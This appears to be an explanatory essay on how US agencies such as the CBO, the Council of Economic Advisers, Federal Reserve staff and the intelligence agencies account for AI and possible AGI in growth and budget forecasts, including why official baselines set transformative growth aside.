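Economists at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency, regularly project the budget and the economy for Congress over the next decade. They can't avoid taking a position on AI, because leaving it out of a forecast amounts to assuming that it will change nothing. In February 2026, they assumed that AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth through 2036, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*.

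### CBO's tenth of a point

CBO (2025) builds its growth forecasts from estimates of labor, capital (machines, buildings, software) and *total factor productivity*, which is how much the economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital. An extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year compounds to about 1 percent after ten years. A gain of that size across the whole American economy would be worth roughly $320 billion a year at its 2026 size, which is a large sum but far less than a second Industrial Revolution would add.

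The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects wider adoption of generative AI to support productivity in 2027 and 2028, while lower immigration and the fading effects of the 2025 tax and spending law slow economic growth. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), CBO projects that growth will average 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036.

CBO's figures for the 2030s are the most informative about its expectations for AI. CBO expects the economy's potential growth to slow from 2.1 percent a year in 2026–2030 to 1.8 percent in 2031–2036, because output per worker will grow more slowly. It expects unemployment to fall to 4.2 percent in 2032 and attributes a slight decline in the share of people in the labor force to demographic changes. If AI could do most office work by 2032 and employers were using it, output per worker ought to be growing faster, and many more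 people would probably be looking for jobs.

CBO's economists used data only up to early December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, has since said he would include "a bigger boost from artificial intelligence", though he doubted that anybody could know the right figure, according to Columbia Gorge News.

The Trump administration was more optimistic about growth in general. According to AEI, it expected long-run growth of 3.0 percent a year, and Lawder and Cowan reported that officials were predicting 3 to 4 percent for 2026. In May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, forecast 5 percent for 2027. Chinn (2026) reported in *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast* that by August the economy was growing about as fast as private forecasters had expected in April. A single year of 5 percent growth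 would be weak evidence about AGI, since the economy grew by about 6 percent in 2021 as it recovered from the pandemic.

### Doubling in 35 years or in four

In their survey of AGI forecasting for RAND, Sarma and colleagues note that researchers often measure transformative AI by whether it makes the economy grow ten times as fast. American growth has been around 2 percent a year, so this standard implies about 20 percent.

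Official forecasters do not expect anything close to that. CBO's director said in October 2026 that the economy would have to grow 5 to 6 percent a year for growth alone to steady the government's debt, and that this was "probably not plausible" (Ma (2026), *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*).

| Growth per year | Where the figure comes from | Time for the economy to double | Size after ten years (today = 100) |
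|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | CBO's average for 2027–2036 | 39 years | 120 |
| 2% | Roughly the recent American average | 35 years | 122 |
| 3% | The administration's expectation | 23 years | 134 |
| 5.5% | Middle of the range needed to steady the debt | 13 years | 171 |
| 20% | Ten times the recent average | 3.8 years | 619 |

The official baseline follows the first row. The administration's forecast is much closer to CBO's than to the last row, even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also talks of 3 percent growth, had described models that "start working to train themselves". He may think such models will matter for rivalry with China long before they matter for GDP, or he may not have connected the two ideas.

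CBO also publishes ranges. It sees about a two-thirds chance that GDP, before adjusting for inflation, will grow by an average of 2.7 to 5.1 percent a year between the end of 2024 and the end of 2036. Transformative AI would push average growth above that range even if it arrived late in the period. If the economy grew normally until the end of 2033 and then by 20 percent a year on top of inflation, the average would be about 8 percent. CBO has not ruled this out, since it leaves about a one-third chance of growth outside the range, but the range doesn't show how likely its economists think this scenario is.

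### Why a baseline can leave out AGI

The purpose of CBO's forecast is a good reason not to read it as a prediction that AGI won't arrive. CBO (2026) describes its baseline as what the budget and the economy would look like if tax and spending laws generally stayed the same. Congress compares proposed laws against it. A senator who proposes a tax cut needs to know how much revenue the government would collect without it, and that estimate is only useful if it is based on a fairly normal future.

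Including a small chance of AGI in CBO's baseline forecast would distort it badly. Suppose CBO's economists saw a 10 percent chance of 20 percent annual growth for the next decade and a 90 percent chance of 1.8 percent. The weighted average is an economy about 1.7 times today's size after ten years, which implies growth of 5.4 percent a year. By the director's figures, that would be about enough to steady the debt. The forecast would then show Congress's main budget problem as solved, despite a 90 percent chance that the debt would keep rising. A separate scenario would be a much better way to present the possibility of AGI.

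The assumption that laws stay the same also fits AGI poorly. In a co-written paper, Elmendorf finds that faster growth from AI can improve the budget if the government does nothing about the disruption, which he does not expect. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, estimated that a once-in-a-generation productivity shock could cut the deficit by about 5 percent of GDP by 2036. They warned that more than half of this gain could disappear, for instance if displaced workers needed support or people lived longer and collected more benefits. CBO projects a deficit of 6.7 percent of GDP that year, so even a very large AI boom might leave it above 4 percent.

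If CBO's economists had thought AI would probably transform the economy before 2036, they could hardly have defended 1.8 percent as the baseline's central figure. But they could have put the chance at 20 or 30 percent, or expected AGI in 2033 and thought businesses would take another decade to reorganize around it.

### The White House economists set AGI aside

In January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when the first countries to industrialize pulled away from the rest. The Council asked whether AI could cause a second such divergence and collected estimates of how much AI would add to GDP.

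Most of those estimates are modest. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American GDP by 0.9 to 1.6 percent, Goldman Sachs expects it to raise world GDP by 7 percent, and the highest estimate for the United States is 20 to 45 percent. These are one-time increases in the size of the economy, spread over a decade. The Council also cites an estimate that the earlier information technology revolution raised American GDP by about 14 percent, more than most of the forecasts for AI.

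CBO's assumption of about 1 percent after ten years is near the bottom of the list. The Council thought the lowest estimates were already in doubt because AI-related investment had added to GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. This is a weak argument, since data center construction counts toward GDP in the year it happens, even if no one ever does anything useful with the computers. Acemoglu was estimating what AI would eventually contribute, and current investment can't show whether his estimate is right.

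All of these forecasts assume that AI can replace only part of human labor. For the case where AI can do every human task, the Council cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which the economy grows by 45 percent a year, doubling in under two years. Normally, a country that keeps adding machines runs short of people to work with them, so each new machine adds less to output than the last. If machines can also do the people's jobs, this shortage never occurs, and the economy can keep putting its output into machines that make more machines.

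By comparison, even the highest of the ordinary estimates, 45 percent after ten years, is less than 4 extra points of growth a year. The Council's table lists no estimate between that one and Hanson's. The economic outlook therefore depends far more on whether AI will be able to do nearly everything than on all the disagreements among the other forecasters combined.

The Council called the implications of AGI "an important topic deserving of further study" but generally outside the scope of a paper on "narrow" AI. It said it concentrated on what economists could already measure because the future was uncertain.

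That choice is reasonable for describing the economy in 2025 but harder to defend for estimates that run to 2035, since the same paper reports METR's trend, in which the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. Sarma and colleagues report that in December 2025 one leading model could complete tasks nearly five hours long about half the time. If the trend continued, AI would be able to do a month's work by the end of 2028 and a year's work around the end of 2030. Succeeding at software projects half the time is not AGI, but an economist who took the trend seriously would at least want a forecast for the case where AI stops being narrow halfway through that decade.

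### The Federal Reserve and the intelligence agencies

Four Federal Reserve staff economists looked for AI's effects in the economic data, mostly in June 2026. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports a steep rise in data center investment and rapid adoption, though most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs were small and mixed. The effects on productivity were also small, and the economists thought its recent improvement probably had causes that predated the spread of generative AI. The paper gives their own views, not those of the officials who set interest rates.

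These findings are good evidence that AI had not transformed the economy by mid-2026, but they don't help much in predicting when it will. The Council of Economic Advisers points out that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that businesses had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. The statistics for June 2026 would probably look much the same whether AGI was two years away or twenty, because companies would still be learning to use the earlier models. An official who relied on GDP to detect the change would therefore detect it very late.

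The intelligence agencies' public assessments treat AI as a danger and as a contest between countries. In Global Trends 2040, a long-range study from 2021, the National Intelligence Council listed runaway AI among possible threats to human existence, along with engineered pandemics and nuclear war. An analyst could include a threat on that list while thinking it very improbable. In the 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, the agencies judged that China's strategy was to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. China could achieve that 2030 goal without AGI if its cheap models were widely used.

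### Who could make a forecast?

The government's main technical experts on frontier models work at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, and do not forecast when AGI will arrive. Repeated tests could still show officials how fast models are improving, but each test soon stops being useful. On one exam covering 57 subjects, the leading model scored about 43 percent in 2020 and 86 percent in 2023, close to a human expert's score. After that, the best models clustered in the high 80s. Companies also train their models for well-known tests, and the questions sometimes leak into the training data.

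Officials have to rely on outside work for forecasts, and one of the fullest guides to it is the RAND survey of April 2026, which Gopal Sarma wrote with Sunny Bhatt, Michael Jacob and Rachel Steratore. They used language models to draft most of the text, then checked and revised it. This is slightly at odds with their own advice that forecasters should be independent of the companies whose future they are predicting, although they found no sign that the models' errors had skewed the analysis in one direction.

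Sarma and colleagues declined to give a date for AGI because they thought such precision would be misleading. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has never arrived. In a review of 95 past predictions, those by experts were indistinguishable from those by amateurs. Some models start from estimates of the human brain's computing power, which differ by factors of ten or more, so a modest change to one input can move the forecast by decades. A forecast can also affect when AGI arrives, because an early date attracts money and talent to the field.

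Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement between forecasters. People with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions, because they disagree about three things:

- **Capability.** Some expect today's methods to reach AGI with more data and computing power, perhaps by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Others think it will take new ideas, which could mean the 2040s or later.
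- **Diffusion.** Some expect very capable AI to spread quickly because it could help to install itself. Others expect regulation, reluctant managers and a lack of robots to slow it down, as happened with electricity.
- **Takeoff.** Forecasters differ on whether AI that automates its own research would race ahead within months or take many years.

CBO's forecast is easiest to reconcile with slow adoption of AI by businesses, because it could then turn out roughly correct even if AGI arrives before the projection period ends. In early 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus, who use a fairly undemanding definition of AGI, had a median arrival date of about 2033, three years before the end of that period.

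Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. For example, they say that if AI automated more than half of AI research, the assumptions behind longer timelines would need revising. Anthropic's estimate for August 2026 is 26 percent, though on a slightly different measure. The government mostly depends on the companies for such figures, because the best evidence is in their internal records. It would also have to check them often, because CBO's outlook appears only about once a year, and the length of task that AI can handle more than triples in that time on the seven-month doubling trend.

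No American agency appears to have published a probability that AGI will arrive by a given year. The White House came closest in 2016, when it called human-level machines "very unlikely" within 20 years. Intelligence analysts use that phrase for chances of 5 to 20 percent, but nothing suggests that the White House was using their scale. The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI and the Super Intelligence Force are both due to report in early 2027, but neither report has to include a probability.
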